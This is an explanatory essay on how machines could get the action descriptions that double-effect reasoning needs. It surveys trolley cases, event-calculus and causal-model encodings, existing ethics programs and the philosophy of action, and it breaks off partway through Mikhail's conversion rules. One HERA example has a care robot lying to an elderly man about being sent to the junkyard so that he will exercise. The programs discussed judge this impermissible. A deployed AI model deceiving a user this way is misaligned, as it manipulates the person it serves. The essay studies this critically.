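# How a machine could obtain the action descriptions that double-effect reasoning needs

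## Double effect and the description it presupposes

According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas. He argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that he intends to save his own life rather than to kill and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic moralists later developed the idea into a set of conditions. Philosophers, doctors and military ethicists have since applied it to bombing, abortion and pain relief for the dying.

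The doctrine of double effect is named for the two effects that one action may have, one that the agent aims at and one that he foresees but does not want. The British philosopher Philippa Foot described them this way in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which brought the doctrine to a wider audience. For Foot, a person intends, in the strict sense, both his ends and his means to them. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends the amputation, even if he regrets it, because it is his means of saving the life.

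### The conditions

Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 is one of the two traditional ones that the encyclopedia prints. In plain words, an act that has a good and a bad effect is permissible only if:

1. the act, taken by itself, is good or at least neutral;
2. the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about;
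4. the good at stake is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad effect.

Plausible modern versions add that the agent must look for a less harmful way to reach the same end. Michael Walzer, writing about war, went further and argued that agents must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to limit the harm.

The doctrine permits a harmful act only if all the conditions hold, though people often misread it as a general excuse for harms that nobody wanted. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to stop the pain, but the act still fails the fourth condition. In traditional Catholic use, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. A looser, secular reading requires only a stronger justification for a harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect.

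### Two trolley cases

The best-known test of the doctrine grew out of the runaway tram example in Foot's article. The driver can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the decision to a bystander instead. The driver has fainted, and the trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. The bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

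Throwing a switch is neutral in itself, and five lives outweigh one. The bystander wants the trolley off the main track, and the death of the man on the side track does nothing to achieve that. Foot pointed out that if the man found a foothold on the side of the tunnel and clung on while the tram went by, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar, because the plan would have worked and the man's survival would make the outcome better.

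Thomson's other case puts the agent on a footbridge above the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. A small shove will drop him in front of the trolley, and his body will stop it, killing him and saving the five. The numbers are the same as at the switch, but now the man's being hit is what saves the five. If he rolled clear of the rails, the plan would fail. So the push breaks the third condition, and on most readings the second as well, since an agent intends his means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) ran both cases through a program in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, with two people to save instead of five, and the push failed only the means condition.

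Thomson's quick test for whether an agent uses someone is whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one man had gone out of existence just before the agent acted. The agent at the switch could have, but the agent on the footbridge could not, because there would have been nobody to push.

Ordinary judgments tend to agree with double effect. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser and colleagues (2007) collected a large set of answers to such dilemmas over the web and found this pattern, which varied little with gender, age or education. This is evidence about how people judge, but it doesn't settle whether they judge correctly. Foot came to reject the doctrine in favour of a distinction between the duty not to injure and the weaker duty to give aid. Thomson appealed to rights, and to whether the agent merely redirects an existing threat.

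Foot's and Thomson's alternatives to the doctrine also require a detailed description of the act. To apply Foot's, someone must already know whether the agent injures people or fails to help them. To apply Thomson's, someone must know what threatened whom, and by what steps the agent redirected the threat. Thomson warned against treating an act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure", and her variation on the footbridge case shows why. Suppose the agent never touches the heavy man and only wobbles the handrail the man is leaning on. Wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody, but Thomson counts among the agent's means everything else he must bring about by wobbling it for the plan to work, including toppling the man off the bridge. An observer who recorded only the movement of the agent's hand would miss the toppling.

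### What must be known before the conditions apply

Nobody can check the four conditions against a bare scene. They apply to a scene that someone has already sorted into an act, its effects, the causal links between them, their values and the agent's intentions. For the two trolley cases the sorting comes out like this:

| | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Throwing the switch | Shoving the man off the bridge |
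| Effects | The trolley changes track; five live; one dies | The man lands in front of the trolley; the trolley stops; five live; he dies |
| Causal links | The change of track saves the five, and separately kills the one | The man's body stops the trolley, and the stop saves the five |
| Values | Five lives against one | Five lives against one |
| Intentions | To turn the trolley and so save the five | To put the man in the trolley's path and so save the five |

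The requirement to look for gentler ways adds the acts that the agent could have done instead, each with its own effects. The table leaves these out.

The causal row matters most, and it is easy to confuse with the order in which things happen. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, the source of the other traditional formulation, requires the good effect to come from the act at least as directly as the bad one in the order of causes, though not necessarily in the order of time. A harm may therefore come first and still be a side effect, so a recording with accurate timestamps does not establish which effect was the means to the other.

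Intentions are harder still to read off a scene. Foot compared merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous with some out-of-work gravediggers who sold the same oil to drum up orders for graves. The sale is the same and so are the deaths. The gravediggers intended the deaths; the merchants could truthfully have replied that it was no part of their plan for anyone to die. (Foot did not let the merchants off. Both groups are murderers, since earning a living does not justify killing customers in either way.)

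Asking people to supply the intentions is a problem because their descriptions partly follow their moral verdicts. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a bystander who turns the trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many readers will want to say that this bystander intended the workman's death, while a bystander who turned it to save five people merely foresaw the death. The two cases have the same causal structure and differ only in the value of what the bystander saved. A description reached this way already contains part of the moral judgment it was supposed to inform.

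### Two languages for writing the description down

A program that applies double effect needs all this in a formal language. The two languages most relevant to the problem divide a scene up differently.

One is the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from what has happened and what actions do. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986. In the simple version that Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, sets out, there are events (actions included), points in time, and fluents. A fluent is anything that can change over time, such as "the trolley is on the side track". Events initiate fluents and terminate them. Three lines are enough for the harm in the switch case:

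```
Initiates(ThrowSwitch, OnSideTrack, t)
Initiates(TrolleyPasses, ManDead, t)  ←  HoldsAt(OnSideTrack, t)
Happens(ThrowSwitch, 1)  and  Happens(TrolleyPasses, 3)
```

Throwing the switch puts the trolley on the side track. The man dies if the trolley is on the side track when it passes. The switch moves at time 1 and the trolley passes at time 3. The main axiom of the calculus is that a fluent holds at a time if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it. So OnSideTrack still holds at time 3, the passing trolley initiates ManDead, and ManDead holds at time 4.

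This conclusion depends on nobody having thrown the switch back at time 2. Shanahan's version handles this by assuming, by default, that no events occur and no effects follow beyond those in the description. The three lines also don't mark any effect as a means. The standard event calculus has no notion of a means, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had to add one.

The other language is the causal model, which consists of variables and of equations that state how each variable depends on others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the switch case two equations, to which the choice of act adds a line:

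```
A  = 1          (1 if the bystander throws the switch, 0 if not)
O1 = 1 − A      (1 if the five die)
O2 = A          (1 if the one man dies)
```

If A is 1, the five live and the one dies, and if A is 0, the reverse happens. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) follows the usual vocabulary, in which factors outside the model fix the *exogenous* variables and the equations then determine the *endogenous* ones.

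The equations are causal, rather than just a record of correlations, because they specify what happens under interventions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. If someone overrides the normal mechanism and sets a high flame to low, the effect of the flame changes, so the meat comes out rare instead of well done, but the gas level, which is a cause of the flame, stays the same.

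This allows something close to Thomson's test. Suppose A stays at 1 but O2 is set to 0, so that the bystander throws the switch and the man somehow survives. O1 is still 0 and the five still live, so his death was not needed to save them.

However, the same two equations remain correct if A stands for the push on the footbridge, since the five live and the man dies if the agent pushes. The model then leaves out the difference between the cases because it has no variable for the man's body being in the trolley's path. Adding that variable as B, with B = A, O1 = 1 − B and O2 = B, restores the difference, because the five die if B is set to 0 while the agent pushes. The encyclopedia entry makes the general point that one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a chosen set of variables, since a larger set may contain a variable that comes between them.

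Even the larger model leaves a problem unresolved. If O2 is set to 0 while B stays at 1, the five still live, so the agent needed the man's body on the track but did not, strictly speaking, need him dead. This gives rise to what philosophers call the closeness problem.

### The shelf case

Thomson also described a switch case in which the side track loops round and rejoins the main line, so that the trolley would reach the five from the other side if the man on the loop were not heavy enough to stop it. The bystander's hand moves exactly as before, but the five now survive only because the man's body stops the trolley. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, and she took the case as a reason to doubt that talk of "using" people explains much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, however, cite findings that people typically judge the loop version less permissible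 than the plain one. Whether or not the extra track matters morally, the loop case shows that one bodily movement can call for two different descriptions.

The same thing can happen in a living room. A tall shelf is tipping towards a child. A man stands beside the shelf, and a care robot can shove him, but the shove will injure him. There is no time to warn anyone.

On the *clearing* reading, the man is in the robot's way. The shove moves him aside, the robot reaches the shelf and catches it, and the man is hurt when he falls. On the *blocking* reading, the shove sends him under the shelf, which strikes him and stops before it reaches the child. As causal models, with Shove at 1 if the robot shoves and 0 if it does not, the two readings are:

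```
Clearing                        Blocking
Clear    = Shove                Struck   = Shove
Injured  = Shove                Injured  = Struck
ChildHit = 1 − Clear            ChildHit = 1 − Struck
```

In both models, shoving the man leaves him injured and the child unhurt, while not shoving him leaves him unhurt and the child hit. The models give different results only under intervention. On the clearing reading, the child is still safe if Injured is set to 0, so the injury is a side effect. On the blocking reading, the shelf lands on the child if Struck is set to 0, so the man's being struck is a means. In an event calculus version, the clearing reading would let the robot catch the shelf only if the fluent "the way is clear" holds, and the blocking reading would have the shelf stop only if "the man is under the shelf" holds.

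The clearing shove can satisfy the doctrine if the child's danger is grave enough, there is no gentler way, and shoving a man is not wrong in itself. Thomson would object to the last assumption, because in her view a shove infringes a person's right even when it does him no harm. The blocking shove fails the doctrine's third condition however much danger the child is in.

The shove looks the same in both cases. The difference would be plain a second later, when either the robot is holding the shelf or the man is underneath it, but the robot has to run the check before it shoves. Which reading is correct depends on where the man will land, how fast the shelf is falling, whether the robot could hold it, and what the robot means to do once the man has moved. Before the shove, the robot has only a stream of camera images, and nothing in them is labeled Clear or Struck. It needs some way to turn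 those images into the right one of the two encodings.

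## What existing double-effect programs are given by hand

The best-known double-effect programs do not produce their own action descriptions. A person reads about the scene, usually in a philosophy paper, and writes the encoding the program uses. The 2017 program by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord shows how much the person has to supply.

### The conditions in the 2017 program

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. To check an act, the program needs a set of background facts, a formula for the situation, the agent, the action, the time t at which the agent acts, and a horizon H, after which effects no longer count. It also needs a utility function, which gives every fluent a number at every moment, and a threshold γ. Fluents with positive numbers are good effects and fluents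 with negative numbers are bad ones. An act complies with the doctrine if:

- **F1:** no rule forbids the action;
- **F2:** its net utility is greater than γ;
- **F3:** the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect;
- **F4:** no bad effect is a means to a good effect.

The sum in F2 runs over every moment between the action and the horizon:

```
Σ (y = t+1 to H)  [ utility at y of the fluents the action starts
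                    − utility at y of the fluents it ends ]   >   γ
```

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe a condition F5, which requires the agent to wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. They left it out of the program because it involves reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which is hard to compute.

The program treats two of these conditions as met by default. An act satisfies F1 if the program cannot derive a prohibition, and it satisfies the second half of F3 if the program cannot derive that the agent intends something bad. If the person writing the encoding forgets a prohibition or a bad intention, the program becomes more permissive and gives no sign that anything is missing.

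*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) informally describes a later version that turns F1 and F2 into conditions on what the agent believes about the act. This version also lets an agent use a harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. The encoding must then also include the agent's beliefs.

### What a person wrote for the trolley cases

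The switch case took 39 formulae and the push case 38. Two people stand at positions 4 and 5 on the main track, and the trolley moves forward one position per moment. In the switch case, a third person stands at position 3 on the side track. In the push case, the agent puts him at position 3 on the main track. The formulae include a rule for the trolley's motion and axioms for what stays the same when nobody acts. The program takes about a second to work out from the formulae where the trolley is at each moment and who dies.

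The utility function is also handwritten. It assigns −1 for each moment that a person is dead and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.5. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they assume such a function exists, and cite arguments that learning one could be very hard.

This function gives nothing a value above zero, so the agent can do good only by preventing deaths. The formula for F2 counts only fluents that the action starts or ends, and the two people on the main track were never dead, so the calculation presumably compares a run with the action to a run without it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both. Under that comparison, the result can depend on the horizon, H. The pushed man dies at moment 3, and the other two would have died at moments 4 and 5. If H is 5, his death contributes −3 and the two prevented deaths would together have contributed −3, so the push gains nothing and fails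 F2. If H is 6, the push has a net gain of 1 and passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't state H for these runs, but they report that the push failed only F4, so H must have been at least 6 if they calculated F2 this way.

The agent's intention comes from one more handwritten line, which states that the agent ought to keep both people on the main track alive. The calculus derives that the agent intends to keep them alive if the agent has this obligation, believes that it does, and knows what situation it is in. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises. They defend the shortcut by pointing out that experimenters also tell human subjects outright to save the people.

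That is a fair defence of the simulation as a model of those experiments, but it means that the intention is the handwritten obligation under a different operator. It also explains why the push passed F3. On most readings of the doctrine, an agent intends his means, but the derivation gives the agent an intention to save the two people and none to put the third in the trolley's path, so the program found no bad intention.

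### Finding a means by deleting objects

To decide whether a bad effect is a means to a later good one, the program deletes every formula that mentions any object in the bad effect, then tries to derive the good effect again. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect counts as a means.

In the footbridge case, the bad effect is the third person's death, and he is the only object it mentions. If every formula about him is deleted, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so his death counts as a means. In the switch case, the same deletion leaves the side track empty and the two people still live, so his death does not count as a means. This is close to Thomson's quick test, which also removes the man.

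Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and give an example where it becomes unintuitive. One effect is "hitting window *w* with bat *b*" and the other is "window *w* is broken". Deleting the objects in the first effect removes the window along with the bat, so the window can't break. The program correctly classifies the blow as a means to the breakage, but it would classify anything else that involved the window the same way.

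This matters when the harm and the benefit fall on the same person. Suppose a drug makes a patient's hair fall out and later cures her cancer. The hair loss doesn't help cure her. But because the bad effect mentions the patient, the program deletes every formula about her, including the one linking the drug to her cure. It can then no longer derive the cure, so it counts the hair loss as a means to it. Much of medicine would fail F4 for this reason.

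The result can also depend on how the author of the encoding words a formula. On the clearing reading of the shelf case, the robot shoves the man aside and catches the shelf, and the man's injury ought to be a side effect. Here are two ways to write that down:

```
Version A
Initiates(Shove(man), WayClear, t)
Initiates(Catch, ShelfHeld, t)  ←  HoldsAt(WayClear, t)

Version B
Terminates(Shove(man), InTheWay(man), t)
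Initiates(Catch, ShelfHeld, t)  ←  nobody is in the way at t
```

The bad effect is that the man is injured, so the program deletes every formula that mentions him. In version A, this removes the only line that makes the way clear, so the robot never catches the shelf and the injury counts as a means. In version B, the deletion leaves nobody in the way, so the robot catches the shelf and the injury counts as a side effect. Both versions describe the scene correctly, and a programmer could easily pick either without noticing that the choice determines the verdict.

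Names cause a similar problem. The test relies on the *unique names assumption*, under which no object has more than one name. Suppose the footbridge encoding uses "P3" for the man in the formula about his death and "the heavy man" in the formula that puts him on the track. Deleting everything about P3 then leaves the heavy man on the track, so the trolley still stops and the push passes F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer a second definition that also deletes any formula containing a name that the program can prove refers to the same object. This works if the encoding includes the fact that P3 is the heavy man. A camera system would not supply that fact if it lost sight of someone behind a shelf and labeled him as a new person when he reappeared.

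### Causal models and logic programs

A causal model avoids deleting objects. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that checks an act against several ethical principles, including double effect. The user lists the available actions and their consequences, writes a true-or-false equation for each consequence, gives each action and consequence a whole-number utility, and states what the agent intends by each action. To see whether a bad consequence is a means to a good one, HERA intervenes to set the bad one to false and checks whether the good one becomes false too. This handles the hair loss example correctly, because the patient without hair loss is still a patient and the drug still cures her.

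One example is a care robot that lies to an elderly man, Mr. Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it can't get him to exercise. The lie causes a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy (+5). He wouldn't exercise without the false belief, so the lie fails the means condition. If the user instead attaches the −1 to the act of lying, the lie fails because the act itself is bad. The verdict is the same, but the robot would give Mr. Smith a different explanation.

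HERA's verdict in another example is harder to accept. An overloaded boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest of them into the sea, and HERA permits this under double effect. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict seems to break the means condition. They explain that throwing the man overboard does not cause his death in the model's sense, because he would have drowned anyway. But their equations also make the sinking depend directly on whether the crew acts, and include no variable for his being in the water. If the user added that variable between the act and the sinking and gave it a negative value, HERA would forbid the act.

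HERA also runs on a humanoid robot called IMMANUEL, which can explain its verdicts aloud. The robot reasons from a set of causal models it already has, so HERA is still not connected to what the robot perceives. Lindner and colleagues extended HERA so that a robot can revise its utilities after seeing people praise or punish something, but the models' equations stay as the user wrote them.

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) extends HERA to the rule that an agent must never treat anyone merely as a means. The user must now also list every person involved, state whether each consequence affects them for better or worse, and choose between two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under the narrow definition, an agent does so only if something that affects the person helps to bring about the goal. Under the broad one,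 it is enough that a direct consequence of the act affects them. Throwing the trolley switch is permissible under the narrow definition and impermissible under the broad one.

Other researchers have used logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote early trolley programs of this kind. The rule for saving the men labels the killing as intentional in the push program and unintentional in the switch program, and a further rule forbids intentional killing. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticised these programs for containing the answer, since the programmer had already made the moral distinction. Each new case also needed a new program.

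Saptawijaya and Pereira's later paper *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* replaces the label with a counterfactual test, in which the harm is a means if the goal would have failed without it. The program can derive this from its rules, but a person still writes the rules and the goal, and the examples are taken "off-the-shelf from the literature".

Berreby and colleagues wanted to shift the moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They modeled the trolley scene without ethical terms, using a version of the event calculus, and added a separate layer of ethical rules. The scene contains both the switch and the footbridge, and the agent can use either. The program itself derives that pushing the man leads to a crash and that this crash prevents the later crash into the five. Berreby and colleagues show the result for the push, which is impermissible because one bad event prevents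 another.

This is an improvement, since nobody tells the program which death is a means. But the derivation depends on a handwritten line specifying that a crash takes the train off its section of track. Without that line, the program could not derive that the man's death prevents anything. Berreby and colleagues also count an event as intended exactly when the agent uses it as a means. They therefore need no list of intentions, but their program cannot represent an agent who wants a harm that is useless to its plan.

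| Program | Description of the world | Values | Intentions | Test for a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Event calculus formulae | A number for each fluent at each moment, a threshold and a horizon | Derived from a handwritten obligation | Delete formulae about the objects in the harm |
| HERA (Lindner and colleagues) | Actions, consequences and equations | A number for each action and consequence | Listed for each action | Set the harm to false and recompute |
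| Berreby and colleagues | Starting facts, with the preconditions and effects of each event | A list of rights and the number of people in each group | None | Trace what each event causes and prevents |
| Saptawijaya and Pereira | Rules from actions to consequences | Which effects are wrong, and preferences among outcomes | The agent's goal | Check whether the goal fails without the harm |

### The smart home that would not evacuate

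Handwritten encodings can go wrong even when their authors know the program well. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a case from Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. They wanted a smart home to get people out during a fire at night, and wrote these equations, shown here in a slightly simplified form:

```
lights_on          :=  turn_lights_on
people_can_see     :=  lights_on  or  daylight
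people_leave_house :=  evacuation_attempt  and  people_can_see
people_are_safe    :=  people_leave_house  or  no danger in the house
```

People being safe was worth +10. The lights being on was worth −1, because lights use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating therefore had a total value of 9.

The program forbade the house from evacuating people with the lights on. If the lights are off, nobody can see, nobody leaves and nobody is safe, so having the lights on is a means to safety. Having them on also has a negative value, so it breaks the means condition. The house could not evacuate people with the lights off either, because they can't find their way out in the dark.

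Dennis and Fisher say they had not fully understood the conditions when they wrote the model. The people who built Juno could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then belong to a variable such as power_used. People would still be safe if the lights somehow used no power, so the electricity use would be a side effect.

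That would repair the means condition, but the printed encoding has other faults. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, which breaks the rule against intending anything bad as long as that consequence has a negative value. Moving the −1 to power_used would fix this too. But the program also requires the agent to intend something of positive value. The encoding lists people leaving the house as intended, but only their being safe has a positive value, so someone would have to add another line before the program would permit the evacuation.

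More fundamentally, the encoding treats an electricity bill as the same kind of bad effect as a death, although the traditional doctrine is about serious harms. The program counts anything with a negative value as a bad effect, and its means condition ignores the size of that value, so a bad effect valued at -1 blocks a benefit of 10 and would block a benefit of 10,000. Each line of the encoding is reasonable by itself. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that having the people affected read and approve such a model isn't enough, because many of them would have missed the problem too.

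### Hand-built models and the verifier reply

The smart home's designers had at least foreseen the scene it faced. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) objects that a person has to build HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent cannot change them when it meets new information or a new environment. He similarly argues that rule-based systems in general can handle only what their designers anticipated. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the need to engineer the models is a limitation, and hope that robots will one day acquire them by watching actions or talking to people. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes another system, built from modules, whose causal component also needs a specification of events and how they depend on each other.

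Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that a double-effect program can be a layer that checks another system, much as a software verifier checks code, rather than running the robot itself. The checked system can use any architecture, provided that it exposes its intentions and prohibitions. The description would then come from that system. They sketch how this might work for two kinds of system, and describe the sketches as preliminary.

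One is a STRIPS-style planner, which represents the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions and a list of facts that it adds or removes, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. The effects and the goal are therefore already explicit. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that one effect is a means to another if an action in the plan has the first as a precondition and a later action adds the second.

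This definition fails in the footbridge case. The agent's plan contains only the push, because the trolley's movements are not the agent's actions. The man's presence on the track is therefore not a precondition of any later action in the plan, so under this definition the push does not use harm as a means. A designer could fix this by adding the trolley's movements to the plan as further actions, but that is again a decision about how to describe the scene.

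The other sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts to maximise a reward without fully seeing the state of the world. The usual version treats each state as a single unit, so it cannot separate a good effect from a bad one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose splitting the state into variables, attaching utilities to their values, and adding explicit goal states to represent intentions. They don't define what counts as a means in this case. The 2017 program doesn't handle uncertainty either, though *Strength Factors* (2017) develops a way to do so for a related logic.

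The verifier reply works best for a system that already plans with named facts and actions. A warehouse robot might have a description of its ordinary work in those terms, and a double-effect layer could reuse most of it. But a person usually wrote that description too, and chose its facts for moving boxes rather than for judging harms. The care robot has only camera images, so its underlying system would still have to obtain a description.

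Nobody appears to have published a double-effect reasoner in 2025 or 2026 that runs on sensor data. The nearest recent work, *Principles2Plan* (2025), describes a platform where a person and a language model together turn general ethical principles into rules for a particular planning problem. That problem is already written in formal terms when they begin.

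## Which events count as actions, and how many there are

Every double-effect program starts from an act that already has a name, such as Push or ThrowSwitch. But an agent throwing a switch also breathes, shifts its weight, casts a shadow and moves the air with its arm. Whoever writes the encoding has to decide which of these events are the agent's actions, and whether moving an arm and throwing a switch are one act or two.

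### Intentional under some description

In *Agency*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1971) used three cases of spilled coffee to explain which events count as actions. One person spills the coffee on purpose. Another spills it while meaning to spill tea, because he thinks the cup holds tea. A third spills it because somebody jiggles his hand. Davidson counts the first two spills as actions and the third as something that happens to the person. The second person doesn't intentionally spill the coffee, but he does intentionally spill the contents of his cup, and that is the same event. So an event is someone's action if he did it intentionally under at least one true description.

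The phrase "under some description" matters because of cases like Hamlet's. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though the man is Polonius. If being intentional were a property of the killing however it was described, the same killing would be both intentional and not intentional.

A careless encoding can run into the same trouble. Suppose it records that the care robot intends event 17, and that event 17 is both the shove and the injuring of the man. The program can then derive, by the ordinary rules for equality, that the robot intends to injure him. Any foreseen harm that the encoding identifies with the act would become an intended harm. To avoid this, the encoding has to attach intentions to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

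Davidson's criterion also requires someone to know what the agent intends before they can pick out any action. He found this disappointing and looked for a mark of action that did not mention intention. The best he found was what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. If a man moves his finger, flicks a switch, lights a room and so alerts a prowler, people say that the man alerted the prowler, even if he didn't know anyone was there. They don't describe objects this way. If Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, they say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did.

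Davidson judged this test unsatisfactory because it works only in some cases and does not explain why the finger movement is an action in the first place. It would help a machine even less. An officer has sunk a ship if he presses a button to order tea and fires a torpedo by mistake, but not if a wave throws him against the same button, and video of the two cases might look nearly the same.

### The man at the pump

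In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is used to request the agent's reasons. The agent can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that".

Her main example is a man who works a pump handle to fill a house's water tank with water that he knows is poisoned. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is pumping to replenish the house's supply, and replenishing it to poison the people inside. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* points out that each answer is often a further description of the same action, though the answers can also refer to things that are not happening yet.

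The answers put the descriptions in order, from moving the arm to pumping, replenishing and poisoning. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention with which he does all the rest. Other true descriptions don't belong in the series, such as that his arm is casting a shadow on a rockery or that the pump is clicking out a rhythm. If he hasn't noticed the rhythm, he can refuse the question of why he is making it.

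Anscombe then changes the case so that the man still knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By her definition, that answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional. He fills the tank intentionally and poisons the household only knowingly, though he does both with the same arm movement. Double-effect reasoning needs this distinction, and a recording of the arm movement wouldn't contain it.

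She also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by what he says, and she offers a partial check. A person can't be doing one thing in order to bring about another while agreeing that the second won't happen. A robot that claims to shove a man to clear its path, while predicting that the shove won't clear it, fails this check. The check doesn't establish how narrowly an agent may describe what it intends, which is the closeness problem.

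### One action or four

Anscombe held that the man at the pump performs one action with four descriptions, and Davidson agreed. In his example, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the pouring and the killing were two actions, one would presumably have to cause the other. But the movement of her hand is enough to cause the king's death, so no further action is needed. Killing him is doing something that causes his death, and she did that when she moved her hand. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

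Philosophers call an action *basic*, or primitive, if the agent doesn't do it by doing something else. For Davidson, basic actions are bodily movements, broadly understood. *Action and Aberration*, a reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, accepts that when someone kills by moving a finger, the killing and the finger movement are one event. But it objects to calling any particular event basic, because the same event would then be both basic and not basic. It instead applies the term to things done, such as moving a finger, as opposed to things done by moving a finger, such as killing.

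Alvin Goldman argued in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that there are four actions at the pump. He held that a particular act is an agent's having a certain act-property at a certain time, and that moving an arm is a different property from poisoning a household. One of his reasons is that the relation expressed by "by" is asymmetric. The man poisons the household by pumping, but he doesn't pump by poisoning the household. Another is Leibniz's law, that if *x* and *y* are the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other. The pumping makes the handle creak, but it sounds wrong to say that the poisoning does.

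The lecture notes *Act individuation and basic acts* describe a challenge to Goldman in return. If four acts are separate but always go together, some relation must connect them, and it can't be causation, because flipping a switch does not cause one's turning on the light. Davidson and Anscombe can answer this easily because they hold that the acts are identical. Davidson can also say that "by" orders the descriptions, not the events. Bennett (1995), in *An Analysis of the 'by'-locution*, similarly treats "by" as a way of joining simple reports of how someone behaves into a longer one.

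### When did the killing happen?

The best-known objection to the one-action view concerns time. Smith shoots Jones on Saturday, and Jones dies on Sunday. If the killing is the shooting, Smith killed Jones a day before Jones died.

Davidson accepts that the queen's act of killing took no longer than the movement of her hand. After that movement, she "has done her work; it only remains for the poison to do its". He thinks the puzzle comes from assuming that an event must contain every consequence its description mentions. A related reply is that the shooting took place on Saturday and became a killing on Sunday, much as a birth may become the birth of a president only fifty years later.

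A third group, which includes Thomson, treats a killing as a sequence that begins with the movement and ends with the death. This gives the killing a sensible end, but it implies that if Smith himself dies on Saturday night, he is still killing someone on Sunday. Pietroski's *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency* offers a version that may avoid this problem. On this version, a shooting is a complex event whose parts are the agent's action and various effects, so the action can end before the shooting does.

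For a program, this is a practical question of where to put the timestamp. Suppose someone shoots a man at moment 1, the man is dead from moment 5, and the horizon is moment 6. If the encoding contains a shot followed by a later death, the death counts as −2 at the 2017 program's rate of −1 per moment. If it contains an action Kill at moment 1 that directly starts the fluent "dead", the man is dead from moment 2 and the death counts as −5. That difference could decide whether the act's benefits outweigh its harms. It is safer to date the movement and the death separately and derive "killing" from the pair, which followers of both Davidson and Goldman could accept.

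### Act trees and Mikhail's conversion rules

Goldman calls the relation between the acts *level-generation*. Flipping a switch generates turning on a light because flipping the switch causes the light to come on. Generation need not be causal, though. Holding an arm out of a car window generates signalling a turn because of a convention, and jumping two metres generates outjumping a rival who jumped less far. Goldman drew these relations as an *act tree*, with a basic act at the bottom and the acts it generates on branches above. *Ways and Means* (1972) explains that he defined a basic act as one whose performance doesn't depend on knowledge of level-generation. The agent can do it without knowing what else to do to bring it about.

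The legal scholar John Mikhail adapted these trees to explain moral intuitions, including those about trolley cases. His trees contain representations of acts in the mind of the person judging, so they don't require Goldman to be right about how many acts there are, and Anscombe could read the same tree as an ordering of descriptions.

Mikhail also proposed rules for getting from a told story to a tree. Suppose an experimenter tells the switch case and ends by saying that the bystander can throw the switch and turn the trolley aside, killing the man on the side track, or can refrain, letting the five die. The conversion goes roughly as follows:

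1. *Temporal structure.* The reader picks out the phrases that describe actions, such as "throw the switch", "turn the trolley aside" and "killing the man", and puts them in order of time.
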